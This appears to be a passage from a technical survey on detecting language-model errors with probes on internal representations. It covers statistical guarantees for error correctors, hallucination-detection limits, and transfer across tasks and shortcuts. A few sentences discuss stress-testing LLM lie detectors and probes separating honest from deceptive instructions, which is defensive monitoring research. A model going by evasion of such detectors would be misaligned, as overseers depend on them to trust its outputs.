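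This fits the arithmetic results. Gemma's next digit is selected by computing a weighted sum for each token, so ten weighted sums must be enough to read that digit from the last layer, as they were in the logistic probe. But Gemma never has to output whether the digit is wrong, so its architecture gives no comparable reason to expect a linear direction for errors.

### Could the probe be working out the answer itself?

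*Grounding Probes* (2026) argues that a multilayer probe can compute its target itself, which makes it hard to separate what the representation contains from what the probe adds. For example, a representation might contain the numbers 327 and 471 but not their sum. A multilayer probe that had learned to add could still output the correct hundreds digit of the sum, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the language model knew the answer.

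Sun and colleagues tested whether the probes were adding the numbers themselves. At layer 5, MLP probes could read the individual digits of both numbers with 88% to 100% accuracy, but probes for the correct sum did well only in much later layers. If the probes had been doing the addition, they should have succeeded as soon as the numbers were readable. The researchers conclude that the later layers contain at least partial information about the correct sum, which the probes may refine. The test isn't conclusive, because the later layers might store the two numbers in a form that is easier to add.

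John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a more general check, the control task, in 2019. Li and Subramani (2025) used it on 25 language models in *Model Internal Sleuthing*. Their probes were trained to identify either a word's base form, such as "walk" for "walked", or its grammatical form, such as the past tense. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random label, so that "walked" might always have the label 7, and trained identical probes to predict it. These labels have no connection with grammar or meaning, so a probe can predict them only by memorising each word's label.

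A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Suppose a linear probe scores 90% on the real task and 40% on the control, while an MLP scores 92% and 60%. The MLP is more accurate, but its selectivity is only 32 points, compared with 50 for the linear probe, so more of its success could be due to memorisation. Li and Subramani found that MLPs were slightly more accurate than linear probes at predicting words' base forms, but less selective. Linear probes were also more selective on average for grammatical forms. Both targets are properties of words, so the result may not hold for detecting errors.

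Lee and colleagues ran a related check by training their probe on random labels, and its AUROC fell to 0.500. But if every answer has its own random label, no probe, however flexible, can predict the labels of new answers. Hewitt and Liang's test is more informative because the same words, with the same random labels, occur in both the training and the test data.

The objection matters a great deal to a researcher who wants to know what a model represents, but much less to a designer who only wants to catch errors. A probe that computes the correct answer itself and flags the model's answer as different has still caught the error. The designer needs to know whether the probe works on new answers, including new kinds of error, and high selectivity doesn't guarantee that it does.

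Memorisation can still mislead the designer if the same questions appear in the training and test data, as they did in HARP's original evaluation. A control task that gives each question one random label would reveal this, because a probe could beat chance only by memorising the labels of questions that appear in both sets.

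## What can be guaranteed about the errors that are caught?

A corrector's results on held-out data only estimate the share of new errors that it will catch. Tyukin and colleagues prove a lower bound on that share in their 2024 work on weakly supervised correctors. The bound holds for any projection map, number of dimensions and data distribution, whereas the separation theorems behind the earlier correctors need linear maps and high-dimensional data. Its main requirement is a set of labelled errors that did not influence the choice of map. Their own test, on broken pottery, had too few errors to set any aside, and the correctors for two of the five vessel forms missed more errors than the bound allows.

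### One threshold per label

The designer starts with a finished classifier and a calibration set, which is a collection of labelled pictures that played no part in training it. The algorithm then treats each label separately:

1. Take all the calibration pictures to which the classifier gave this label, and separate the wrong decisions from the correct ones. Let M be the number of wrong ones.
2. Choose a projection map without using the calibration set. Tyukin and colleagues give suspicious cases low scores.
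3. Choose Δ, the share of the known errors that the corrector should catch.
4. Sort the scores of the M known errors from lowest to highest, and put the threshold at the k-th score, where k is ΔM rounded up.
5. Reject the label of a new picture if its score is at or below the threshold.

For the first vessel form in the pottery test, M was 288 and Δ was 0.9167, so the threshold lies at the 264th score. Only the errors determine the threshold, but some correct decisions also score below it and are wrongly flagged as errors.

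### The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality

The corrector catches a share Δ of the known errors by construction, but it may catch a smaller share of new ones. Let P(s) be the probability that a new error scores s or less, and let P̂(s) be the share of the M known errors with scores of s or less. The designer can compute P̂ but needs to know P at the threshold.

Aryeh Dvoretzky, Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1956 that the two curves are unlikely to be far apart anywhere. Pascal Massart found the sharp constant, 2, in 1990, as *How Much Data Is Enough?* (2025) recounts. The inequality is

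Pr(largest gap between P̂ and P > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2Mε²)

The proof of the guarantee needs only three more steps:

1. If the largest gap is at most ε, the corrector catches at least Δ − ε of new errors.
2. The probability of this is at least 1 − 2 exp(−2Mε²).
3. In the remaining cases, assume the worst, which is that the corrector catches nothing.

Multiplying the first two quantities and choosing the most favourable ε gives the bound:

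ρ(Δ, M) = max over ε of (Δ − ε)(1 − 2 exp(−2Mε²))

For Δ = 0.9167 and M = 288, the best ε is about 0.095. The probability of a gap larger than ε is then at most 1.1%, so the corrector catches a new error of this kind with a probability of at least (0.9167 − 0.095) × 0.989 ≈ 0.81. This bound depends only on Δ and M, so the designer can calculate it before computing any scores.

The theorem also bounds the probability that the corrector accepts a new correct decision. If a share a of the M₊ known correct decisions scores at or below the threshold, this probability is at least 1 − a − ε − 2 exp(−2M₊ε²), again for the best ε. This bound depends on the map, since a good map keeps the share a small.

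### A simpler bound from ranks

A shorter argument gives a much better figure for the same corrector. Put the new error together with the M known ones. If all of them come from the same source in random order and no scores are tied, the new error is equally likely to take any of the M + 1 ranks. The corrector catches it if it is among the k lowest, so the probability is exactly

k/(M + 1)

For the first vessel form, this is 264/289 ≈ 0.91, compared with 0.81 from the theorem. The argument is the basis of conformal prediction, a family of methods that attach guarantees to any model's output. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) traces it to work by Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik in 1998.

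The difference is largest when few errors are known. Suppose the designer sets the threshold at the highest score among the known errors, so that the corrector rejects all of them. The rank argument then requires nine known errors to guarantee a 90% chance of catching the next one, whereas the theorem requires about 320.

Both probabilities average over two random draws, the calibration set and the new error. In practice the designer draws one calibration set and keeps the resulting threshold, which may catch fewer errors than average. If the errors are independent and have no tied scores, the share of new errors that a particular threshold catches follows a beta distribution with parameters k and M + 1 − k, whose mean is k/(M + 1). *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas, 2026) gives an example with 30 calibration cases and a threshold at the 28th.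 The average rate is 90%, but about 15% of calibration sets give a threshold that catches less than 85% of new errors, and about 4% give one that catches less than 80%.

The next table applies these results to the five pottery correctors, as if their maps had met the theorem's condition. The last column gives the rate that a designer can expect to exceed with 95% probability. All guarantees are rounded down.

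| Vessel form | Known errors M | Rank k | Theorem's bound | Rank bound k/(M + 1) | Rate exceeded in 95% of calibration sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 288 | 264 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 53 | 42 | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 64 | 52 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 1,562 | 1,503 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 45 | 35 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.65 |

The 95% figures are higher than the theorem's in every row, although they are a stronger kind of guarantee. They require independent errors, whereas the average rate k/(M + 1) requires only a random order.

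The theorem is weaker here because its inequality covers every possible threshold at once, while the corrector uses only one. The wider coverage is useful if the designer wants to see results before choosing Δ. A designer might try Δ = 0.95, find that the corrector rejects too many correct decisions, and switch to 0.85. The rank bound no longer applies after such a choice. *Post-selection Inference for Conformal Prediction* (2023) makes this point about conformal prediction in general, and restores the guarantee with bands that hold for the whole curve at once, as the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality does. With 288 errors, the band is 0.08 wide on each side at 95% confidence, so whatever threshold the designer picks, its true rate is at most 8 percentage points below its rate on the known errors.

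### Why any map qualifies

The projection turns each case into a single number, and both proofs use only the order of these numbers. The same guarantee therefore holds for a weighted sum, a squared distance and a neural network with a million weights, provided that the designer fixed the map before seeing the calibration errors.

Even a useless map can meet the guarantee. If the map assigns each picture a number unrelated to whether its label is right, the corrector for the first vessel form still catches about 91% of errors, because it rejects about 91% of all labels. The guarantee therefore doesn't show whether a map is good. A better map catches the same share of errors while rejecting fewer correct labels.

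### What reusing the data costs

The guarantee fails if the designer fits the map to the same errors used to set the threshold. Because the map has adapted to them, those errors are no longer typical and tend to score lower than new errors.

In the extreme case, the map memorises the known errors, like the lookup table described earlier. It scores each known error −1 and every other representation +1. It therefore catches no new errors except exact copies of known ones, although the rank formula would give a catch rate of 288 in 289.

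A linear map with few weights can't memorise so freely. Suppose errors and correct decisions have the same distribution, with independent standard normal coordinates. The designer uses the direction from the mean of the correct decisions, which is known exactly, to the mean of the known errors. This direction reflects only chance, but the known errors still lie further along it than new ones do. The table shows the approximate share of new errors the corrector would catch at the thresholds for the fifth and first vessel forms.

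| Map | 45 known errors, k = 35 | 288 known errors, k = 264 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | 76% | 91% |
| 14 fitted weights | 57% | 87% |
| 119 fitted weights | 19% | 77% |
| 512 fitted weights | under 1% | 51% |

A linear map on the reduced pottery representations has 14 weights. A full quadratic map on the same 14 coordinates has 119, because it adds 105 squares and products. These aren't normally distributed, so the quadratic map's exact losses would differ from those in the table, but the table still shows why a more flexible map needs more protection. A linear map on all 512 numbers is worse still, because it has even more weights to fit.

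Merely choosing between finished maps can also void the guarantee. An exercise in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* asks the reader to explain why this happens with only two candidates, if the calibration data decide between them. Yang and Kuchibhotla bound the damage in *Selection and Aggregation of Conformal Prediction Sets* (2021). Applied to a corrector, their result says that if the designer picks the best of K maps on the M known errors, the average catch rate falls below its target by at most about

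(√(½ ln 2K) + ⅓)/√M

With 288 errors, the loss is 9 percentage points for ten candidates and 18 for a million. With 45 errors, it is 23 and 45 points. The loss grows slowly with K, but the formula gives no guarantee for an infinite family, such as all linear maps or all networks of a certain size.

Splitting the data restores the full guarantee. The designer fits the map, or chooses among candidate maps, on one part of the errors and sets the threshold on the other. The second part did not influence the map, so the map can be as flexible as the designer likes. If it overfits the first part, the corrector rejects more correct decisions, but the guaranteed catch rate still holds.

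Using separate errors to fit the map and calibrate the threshold leaves a smaller sample for each step. If the designer of the fifth pottery corrector kept 23 of the 45 errors for calibration and put the threshold at the 18th score, the average rate would be 75%, about the same as before. But 95% of calibration sets would give a rate above about 60%, down from 65%, and only 22 errors would remain for fitting the map. Liang, Zhu and Barber (2024), in *Conformal prediction after data-dependent model selection*, develop a method that avoids the extra split when choosing among a finite list of models. It includes the new case in the selection step, so that the new case and the calibration cases influence the choice equally.

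A designer with few errors can also fit the map to correct decisions alone, which are usually plentiful, and use all the errors to set the threshold. The guarantee on caught errors still holds, because it requires only that the map be independent of the calibration errors. One such map is the distance from the average correct decision. It may be less accurate than a map fitted to errors. The second guarantee, on accepted correct decisions, still requires some correct decisions that the designer did not use for fitting.

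### The pottery test

The test used fragments of Roman pottery. Tyukin and colleagues had few real photographs of some forms, so they trained a version of the Inception network first on 80,640 synthetic images of each form and then on real ones. The classifier still performed poorly. On the test photographs, it recognised 95% of the fragments of form 4 but only 8% of those of form 2, and it labelled most pictures "form 4".

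They used 3,540 further photographs to build the correctors described earlier, with one Fisher discriminant per label, on 14 principal components instead of all 512 numbers. They had too few labelled pictures to split, so they used the same ones to fit the maps and set the thresholds. They acknowledged that this departs from the theorem's assumptions, but hoped that the stability of Fisher discriminants would limit the effect.

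The rows of the next table are the labels that the classifier gave. The percentages of errors and correct decisions are calculated from the published counts.

| Label | Theorem's limit on accepted errors | Errors accepted, fitting data | Errors accepted, test data | Correct decisions accepted, fitting data | Correct decisions accepted, test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form 1 | 19% | 10% | 12% | 34% | 29% |
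| Form 2 | 43% | 36% | 31% | 73% | 73% |
| Form 3 | 39% | 33% | 58% | 76% | 81% |
| Form 4 | 9% | 4% | 4% | 21% | 9% |
| Form 5 | 46% | 40% | 73% | 78% | 84% |

The corrector for form 3 accepted 7 of 12 test errors, and the one for form 5 accepted 11 of 15, both well above the theorem's limit. Tyukin and colleagues attribute this to the small number of test errors. If the true rates were exactly at the limits, results at least this bad would occur 14% of the time for form 3 and 3% for form 5. But the limits are loose, because with maps chosen in advance the algorithm would accept on average only about 20% of new errors for form 3 and 24% for form 5. The probabilities then fall to 0.8% and 0.06%, even allowing for an unlucky calibration set.

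Reusing the data probably explains part of the excess. In the example above, fitting 14 weights to 45 errors raised the share of accepted errors from 24% to 43%. With the published values of Δ, the algorithm should also accept at most 12 of the 64 known errors in the fitting data for form 3 and 10 of the 45 for form 5, but the published counts are 21 and 18. The counts exceed the algorithm's limit for all five labels, so the experiment can't have used exactly the thresholds that the algorithm prescribes.

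The correctors for forms 1 and 4 caught most errors but also rejected most correct labels. The classifier labelled 709 of the fitting pictures "form 1", and 421 of these labels were correct. The corrector accepted 145 of the correct labels, or 34%. For form 4, it accepted 182 of 870 correct labels, or 21%, and on the test photographs only about 15 of 173. Even if the maps had met the theorem's conditions, its second bound would guarantee that the correctors accept only 25% of correct decisions for form 1 and 14% for form 4.

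Across all five labels, the correctors caught about 90% of the errors in the 887 test photographs and accepted about 29% of the correct decisions. The system gave an answer for only 157 photographs, but 69% of those answers were correct, compared with 42% of the labels for all the photographs. This can be useful to an archaeologist who would otherwise have to check every label. Like the earlier CIFAR-10 test, the study doesn't compare the correctors with a threshold on the classifier's own confidence.

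The correct way to combine the per-label bounds into one figure for the whole system is to weight each by the share of all errors that carry its label. With the error counts from the fitting data, the theorem's bounds combine to about 87%. Tyukin and colleagues give a different formula, which weights each label by the probability that it is not the true one. For five labels these weights add up to 4, so the formula can give a probability above 1.

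The journal version, *Coping with AI errors with provable guarantees* (Tyukin, Tyukina and colleagues, 2024), adds upper and lower bounds on the probability of errors in the corrected system. The designer can compute these bounds from the corrector's training data alone, and they also cover settings where class frequencies change. In a second application, the paper uses correctors to moderate the responses of large language models. *A statistical measure of trust in generative AI* (2026) uses essentially the same thresholds and proof for "confidence judges", which accept or reject generative models' outputs.

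### How many accepted answers are wrong?

A high catch rate doesn't guarantee that accepted answers are reliable. On the test photographs, the corrector for form 4 caught 96% of the errors, but 17 of the 32 labels it accepted were wrong. This happened because errors were very common and the corrector accepted few correct labels.

A user who acts on accepted answers may therefore prefer a limit on the share that are wrong. Balaji (2026), in *Certified by Abstention*, studies this kind of guarantee for seven open language models solving school-level maths problems. One signal was a linear probe on the models' representations, so this was an own-answer test. Balaji used separate problems for fitting the probe and for calibration, with 67 to 158 calibration problems per model.

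The procedure tests up to 20 thresholds and certifies the most permissive one that passes. A threshold passes if the calibration answers it accepts contain so few errors that a true error rate above the target α is implausible. If none passes, the system accepts no answers.

This requires many calibration answers. Suppose the target error rate among accepted answers is 10%, and the certificate may fail with a probability of at most 10%, split evenly across 20 thresholds, or 0.5% each. If 10% of accepted answers were wrong, the probability that m accepted answers would all be right by luck is 0.9ᵐ, which first falls below 0.5% at m = 51. The designer therefore needs at least 51 accepted calibration answers if none are wrong, and more if any are. For a target of 5%, the minimum is 104.

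With so few problems, the standard procedure usually issued no certificate. Balaji set the target error rate at three quarters of each model's error rate and compared three signals on each of the seven models. In 15 of the 21 combinations, the procedure issued a certificate for at most 10% of random calibration sets. The linear probe did best and let the system accept about three times as many answers as a signal based on the model's token probabilities. A revised procedure raised the average share of accepted answers from 5% to 16%. It fixes the thresholds in advance and tests them in order, starting where a certificate is possible, so it doesn't have to divide the allowed 10% chance of failure among them.

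Rare certificates can also be unreliable, even when the procedure seldom fails overall. If a procedure fails with probability at most δ and issues a certificate with probability p, an issued certificate can be wrong with probability as high as δ/p. In one of Balaji's simulations, the standard procedure issued a certificate in only 0.4% of cases, and 69% of those certificates were wrong. Its overall failure rate was still below 0.3%, well within the permitted 10%. The violations were mostly small, with true error rates typically 4% to 12% above the target in relative terms. Users see only issued certificates, so the guarantee is of little use to them unless they also know p.

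### Why a detector needs labelled errors

All the guarantees on caught errors depend on having known errors, and with none (M = 0) the rank bound is 0. Using only correct decisions, a designer can limit the number of false alarms by setting a threshold that accepts 95% of those decisions, but can't determine what share of errors the threshold will catch.

*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result in a much more abstract setting. Each possible world is represented by the set of statements that are true in it. The detector has a list of candidate sets but is not told which one is the real one, K. It receives the true statements one by one, in any order and possibly with repetitions. It can also check whether the language model would produce any given statement. The model hallucinates if G, the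 set of statements it would produce, contains anything outside K. After each step, the detector outputs a guess about whether the model hallucinates. It succeeds if its guesses are correct from some point on.

With true statements alone, this is possible exactly when the detector could eventually identify K. E. Mark Gold began studying this identification problem in 1967, and Dana Angluin showed in 1980 that it is solvable only for quite restricted lists of candidates.

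To see the difficulty, let the statements be the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on. K is either the set of all these numbers or a set that runs from 1 to some last number, such as {1}, {1, 2} or {1, 2, 3}. If the model would produce every number, it hallucinates when K has a last number, but not when K contains all numbers.

An adversary first shows the detector the number 1 repeatedly. This is consistent with K = {1}, so the detector must eventually classify the model as hallucinating. The adversary then shows 2 repeatedly until the detector does so again, and continues with 3, 4 and so on. The adversary eventually shows every number, so K contains all numbers and the model never hallucinated. But the detector has been wrong infinitely many times, and no detector can avoid this, however much computing power it has.

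Not every infinite list of candidates causes this problem. Karbasi and colleagues state that detection is impossible for the list consisting of the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on. This appears to be a mistake, because the greatest common divisor of the numbers seen so far eventually identifies K.

Labelled errors remove the difficulty for every countable list of candidates. The detector now receives every statement, labelled true or false. For each false statement, it checks whether the model would produce it, and if so, it guesses from then on that the model hallucinates. Since every false statement eventually appears, the detector eventually flags any model that produces one, and it never flags a model that produces none.

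The theorem is narrower than its title suggests, because it concerns whether a model ever produces a falsehood rather than whether a particular answer is wrong. It also requires the detector to succeed for every candidate world and every order of the statements, so a detector fitted without labelled errors may still work well on real data. The positive result is just as abstract, since it sets no limit on how many labelled errors the detector needs. The rank bound does give a numerical guarantee for one projection map and one threshold, but only if new errors come from the same source as the known ones.

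## Does a projection still work on errors it was not fitted to?

Projections often work much less well on new kinds of data. Some probes work almost as well when the questions change, while others do no better than guessing. In a small pilot, a direction fitted to supplied answers failed completely on the model's own answers. Probes for faulty tool calls worked fairly well on kinds of error they had not been fitted to, but probes for fake citations failed when they were fitted to one part of a citation and tested on another. In the clearest direct comparison, a small neural network beat linear maps on new data, though usually by less than on the kind of data it was fitted to.

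### From one dataset to another

Lee and colleagues computed the difference of class means separately for TruthfulQA, HaluEval and FaithDial. The cosine between pairs of these directions averaged 0.12 over three models. Random directions in 4,000 dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.013, so the datasets' directions are only slightly similar. When the researchers split TruthfulQA into halves with different question categories, the cosine between the two halves' directions was 0.85.

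Example (a), with class means 1.4 apart and equal noise in every direction, shows what a low cosine costs. A direction with cosine c to the best one keeps only a share c of the separation:

| Cosine with the best direction | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 |
| 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 0.12 | 0.55 |

Real noise differs between directions, so the cosine predicts the AUROC only roughly. Their correlation was 0.86 across transfers between the three datasets.

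Lee and colleagues conclude that each dataset contains its own type of hallucination with its own direction, and that differences in format matter less. But the two halves of TruthfulQA share both a format and a type of error, so either could explain their high cosine. *HACK* (2025) reports that linear probes lost less than 5% of their performance when moved between different prompts for the same trivia questions. This favours Lee and colleagues' explanation, because it suggests that changing the prompt alone has little effect.

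Probes fitted to models' own answers show a similar pattern. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) fitted penalised logistic regressions to answers on seven datasets of general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and arithmetic. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5. Probes worked on one another's data within general knowledge, but mostly failed between general knowledge, biology and maths. Cosine similarity explained only about 35% of the variation in the loss when probes were used on other datasets. Sparse probes for different tasks also used almost entirely different coordinates, but this is weaker evidence because Lee and colleagues' most heavily weighted coordinates changed even between folds of one dataset.

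*Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) estimated directions from only 50 supplied questions per task. In two small models, the directions for science questions, school biology and TruthfulQA had cosines below 0.15 with one another. Some of this is due to noise, because the published signal-to-noise ratios imply that even two estimates from different questions of the same task would have a cosine of only about 0.4 in the Llama model and 0.6 in the Qwen model. The science direction still beat the model's token probabilities by 6 to 20 percentage points on related school subjects. A low cosine between two estimated directions therefore doesn't prove that neither is useful for the other's task.

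A probe's performance on the dataset it was fitted to is a poor guide to its performance on other datasets. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026), a probe fitted to biology questions had an AUROC of 0.969 on those questions but only 0.626 and 0.646 on two general-knowledge sets. A probe fitted to one of those sets, NQ-Open, scored 0.702 on it and 0.809 on the biology questions. Transfer evidently also depends on how easy the errors in the new dataset are to detect. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes fitted to simple factual statements did better on exam questions than probes fitted to exam questions.

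Two studies fitted probes to RAGTruth, a collection of answers based on source texts, and got very different results on other datasets. In *Grounding Probes*, a separate model read each source text and answer, and the probes scored 0.84 to 0.94 on HaluEval's question answering but only 0.64 to 0.70 on its summaries, although RAGTruth contains summaries too. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) tested probes fitted to RAGTruth on the question set SQuAD, where logistic regression scored 0.51.

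### From supplied answers to the model's own

Lee and colleagues ran a pilot on 817 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's own answers, 370 of which were hallucinated. The direction fitted to supplied answers scored 0.477 on this set, within sampling error of 0.5. Its cosine with the corresponding direction for the model's own answers was −0.095.

Comparing 0.477 with the 0.943 on supplied answers is slightly unfair, because 0.477 comes from a raw difference of means and 0.943 from a penalised logistic regression. The raw difference scored 0.815 on supplied TruthfulQA answers with the base version of the same model, so the drop to 0.477 is still a drop from useful detection to guessing.

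A probe's high AUROC on supplied answers, such as the mean-shift study's average of 0.952, is therefore not evidence that it can detect the model's own errors. A designer has to fit and test an error corrector on the model's own output. Probes can succeed there, as the tool-calling results below show.

A language model computes the same representation for a given text whoever wrote it, so the effect of authorship must come from differences in the texts themselves. A model usually assigns fairly high probability to its own answers but may assign less to supplied falsehoods, so a probe fitted to those falsehoods could partly be detecting unlikely text.

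*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) describes a dataset designed to expose probes that rely on likelihood. The prompt contains example questions with wrong answers and a scoring rule that rewards falsehood, which makes the false answer more likely than the true one. A probe that relies on likelihood should then rank the false answer above the true one. But likelihood can't fully explain Lee and colleagues' results, because a score based on it alone reached only 0.594 on supplied TruthfulQA answers.

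How well a probe works also depends on where it reads the representation. When Bhandari and colleagues applied their trivia probes to answers without the appended "True" or "False", the neural network probe still worked well on Gemma but was near chance on Llama, and no probe beat chance on Qwen.

### New kinds of tool-calling error

A tool call is a request that a language model writes for another program to execute, such as a weather query with a city and a date. Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, had 18 models write 750 calls each: 600 in Python, 100 in Java and 50 in JavaScript. A checker labelled each call as correct or as one of six kinds of error:

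- a wrong but plausible value
- a missing parameter
- broken syntax
- an unnecessary call
- an invented tool or parameter
- a value of the wrong type, such as text instead of a number.

Ordinary software can often catch type errors and broken syntax easily. A detector would be most useful for errors that are harder to catch, such as a wrong city in a valid weather query.

The researchers excluded four models that got about a fifth or more of their calls wrong, leaving 14. At every fifth layer, they fitted a logistic regression to the representation at the call's last token, using 70% of the calls. For most models, the regressions had an AUROC above 0.80 at most layers, with the best results in the middle and late layers. AUROC was about 0.06 higher for models with 70 billion parameters than for those with about eight billion. Perplexity, which is higher when the model assigned less probability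 to its own call, had an average AUROC of 0.80 for the large models and 0.62 for the small ones.

These scores are imprecise because each model made only 66 to 123 errors and the test set contained about 20 to 37 of them. With 20 errors, an AUROC of 0.85 has a standard error of about 0.05.

False alarms are also common. At a threshold that catches 90% of errors, the probes rejected about 34% of correct calls for the large models and 50% to 60% for the small ones. If 100 of 1,000 calls were errors, a large model's probe would catch 90 of them and raise about 306 false alarms.

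Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues fitted probes to three kinds of error (wrong values, missing parameters and broken syntax) and tested them on three others (unnecessary calls, invented names and wrong types). They also did the reverse, and repeated the experiment with a different division of the six kinds. With the first division, the probes scored above 0.75 in both directions for many models, and scored 0.05 to 0.1 higher for the large models than for the small ones. The researchers conclude that the probes detect incorrectness in general.

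The programming language could be a simpler explanation for part of this result. The 14 models got 88% to 98% of their Python calls right, but only 53% to 65% of their Java calls and 42% to 76% of their JavaScript calls. Given these accuracies, a rule that flags every Java and JavaScript call would have an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.79, depending on the model, and 0.72 on average. If both groups of errors are concentrated in those two languages, a probe that recognises the language will seem to transfer between the groups.

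Results from a second dataset, Glaive, which has more than 35,000 Python calls, suggest that the probes also detect something else. Probes fitted and tested on Glaive had an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.98 for five small models, even when they had to detect only wrong values. But probes for wrong values reached only about 0.70 to 0.75 when they were fitted on either Glaive or the original benchmark and tested on the other. A good test would split errors by type again, using only Python calls.

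The mix of errors a model makes can also distort comparisons between models. Probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 0.90 to 0.95, compared with 0.72 to 0.83 for Hermes-3, which was trained for tool use from the same base model. However, 79% of the Llama model's errors were type errors, so its probes mostly had to detect one kind of mistake.

### Fake citations

A reference that a language model invents can have a false title, author list, venue, year or DOI (a document's permanent identifier). Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, asked Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct for references on 50 computer science topics and checked every field against a database and the web. They fitted a linear probe to the tokens of each field, with no topic in both the fitting and the test data.

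The probes had AUROCs between 0.81 and 0.92 when tested on the reference field they were fitted to, and between 0.46 and 0.59 when tested on other fields. An entirely invented reference is wrong in most fields, so a general signal of invention should have carried over at least partly.

This seems to contradict the tool-calling study, but the probes in that study were always applied to the last token of the call, whatever the error. In the citation study, a probe fitted to the tokens of authors' names was tested on the digits of a year, so the position and content of the tokens changed along with the kind of error. Bhandari and colleagues showed that a change of position alone can make a probe fail. Fitting all five citation probes at the end of the reference would show how much of the failure comes from the change in the kind of error.

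### Signals that merely accompany errors

Suppose that wrong answers score 1.4 higher than correct ones within both history and maths, but that every maths answer scores 5 points higher than it would in history. The spread is 1 throughout, so the AUROC within each subject is 0.84. If a researcher pools equal numbers of answers from the two subjects, the AUROC depends on where the errors are:

| Wrong answers in history | Wrong answers in maths | Pooled AUROC |
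|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.67 |
| 20% | 80% | 0.91 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.31 |

The detector is the same in all three rows. It appears excellent in the second row because maths answers there are usually wrong, and it would fail where history answers are usually wrong.

Dubanowska and colleagues found such an inflated score on RAGTruth. For Llama-2-7B, 86% of the texts written from structured data contained hallucinations, compared with about half of the answers to questions and 46% of the summaries. ReDeEP, a published detector based on the model's internals, had an AUROC of 0.73 overall but 0.40, 0.64 and 0.58 on the three tasks separately. A rule that flagged every text written from structured data and nothing else scored 0.71, while two other published detectors scored 0.70 and 0.71. A linear probe could identify the structured-data task perfectly from the representation, so any probe fitted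 to the pooled data could use the task as a shortcut for predicting hallucinations.

In *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025) altered correct answers in controlled ways and tested nonlinear scores that need no training. Two of these scores are based on how the representations of an answer's tokens spread out. The hidden score is the logarithm of the volume the representations span, divided by the number of tokens. Matrix entropy measures how evenly they spread over different directions. The table gives AUROCs, each at the best layer, over questions about multiplication, historical dates and word counts.

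| Change to the answer | Hidden score | Matrix entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Very wrong number | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Answer to a different question | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Answer cut off early | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| Answer repeated with contradictory numbers | 0.03 | 1.00 |

Both scores were much better at detecting irrelevant answers than wrong ones. The hidden score ranked nearly all self-contradictory answers as more trustworthy than correct ones. Answer length may explain the matrix entropy results. Matrix entropy can't exceed the logarithm of the number of tokens, so it tends to be high for repeated answers and low for truncated ones.

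Mixing subjects also masked part of the signal. For very wrong numbers, the hidden score reached 0.92 on multiplication and 0.69 on dates, but only 0.57 when the researchers pooled all three subjects.

Spurious correlations in the language model's own training data can cause a different problem. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained small models on profiles of 20,000 invented people. With probability ρ, a person's surname determined an attribute such as birthplace; otherwise the attribute was random. A model trained with a high ρ may confidently name a Russian city when asked for the birthplace of an unknown person whose surname ends in "kov". As ρ rose towards 0.9, every detector they tested, including a linear probe, became much worse.

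Here the model represents its guess much like a fact it has learned, so the representation may contain little sign of the error for a probe to detect. A detector fitted to errors that the model makes when it is uncertain will probably miss these confident ones. Wang and colleagues found the same with real questions. They sorted the answers of GPT-OSS-20B and a Qwen model by how often the names in the question and the answer appear in the same Wikipedia articles. In the group where these names appeared together most often, most detectors were barely better than chance.

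### Checks that expose a shortcut

Several inexpensive checks can show whether a projection depends on something that merely accompanies errors:

- **Score the obvious features alone.** These include length, task and programming language. Lee and colleagues found that length alone scored at most 0.610 on their datasets, and that removing its effect changed their probe's AUROC by no more than 0.003.
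- **Report each group separately.** A detector that works only on pooled data is probably recognising the group. Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question, as Sharma and colleagues did, also removes the effect of difficulty.
- **Reverse the correlation.** A test set with unusually likely falsehoods, or with long correct answers and short wrong ones, makes a shortcut give the wrong ranking.
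- **Negate the statements.** In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes from layers 4 to 10 were nearly perfect on simple statements but had an AUROC near 0 on statements containing "not". They ranked false statements as true and true ones as false. Probes from the middle layers worked on both.
- **Keep the direction fixed, and also refit it.** *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) recommends reporting both. If the fixed direction fails and a refitted one succeeds, the information is still in the representation but the old direction no longer extracts it.
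- **Remove the error and keep the setting.** In the same paper, probes could tell honest from deceptive instructions even when the model's response contained no claim that could be a lie. A high score on that task therefore isn't evidence of lie detection.

### Do nonlinear maps transfer better?

Bhandari and colleagues compared linear and nonlinear maps directly. They applied their TriviaQA probes unchanged to HaluEval questions and to PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things. A dash marks a result that was not clearly better than chance.

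| Model and test set | MLP | Fisher discriminant | Logistic regression | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, HaluEval | 0.745 | 0.703 | 0.667 | 0.616 |
| Gemma, PopQA | 0.653 | 0.558 | – | – |
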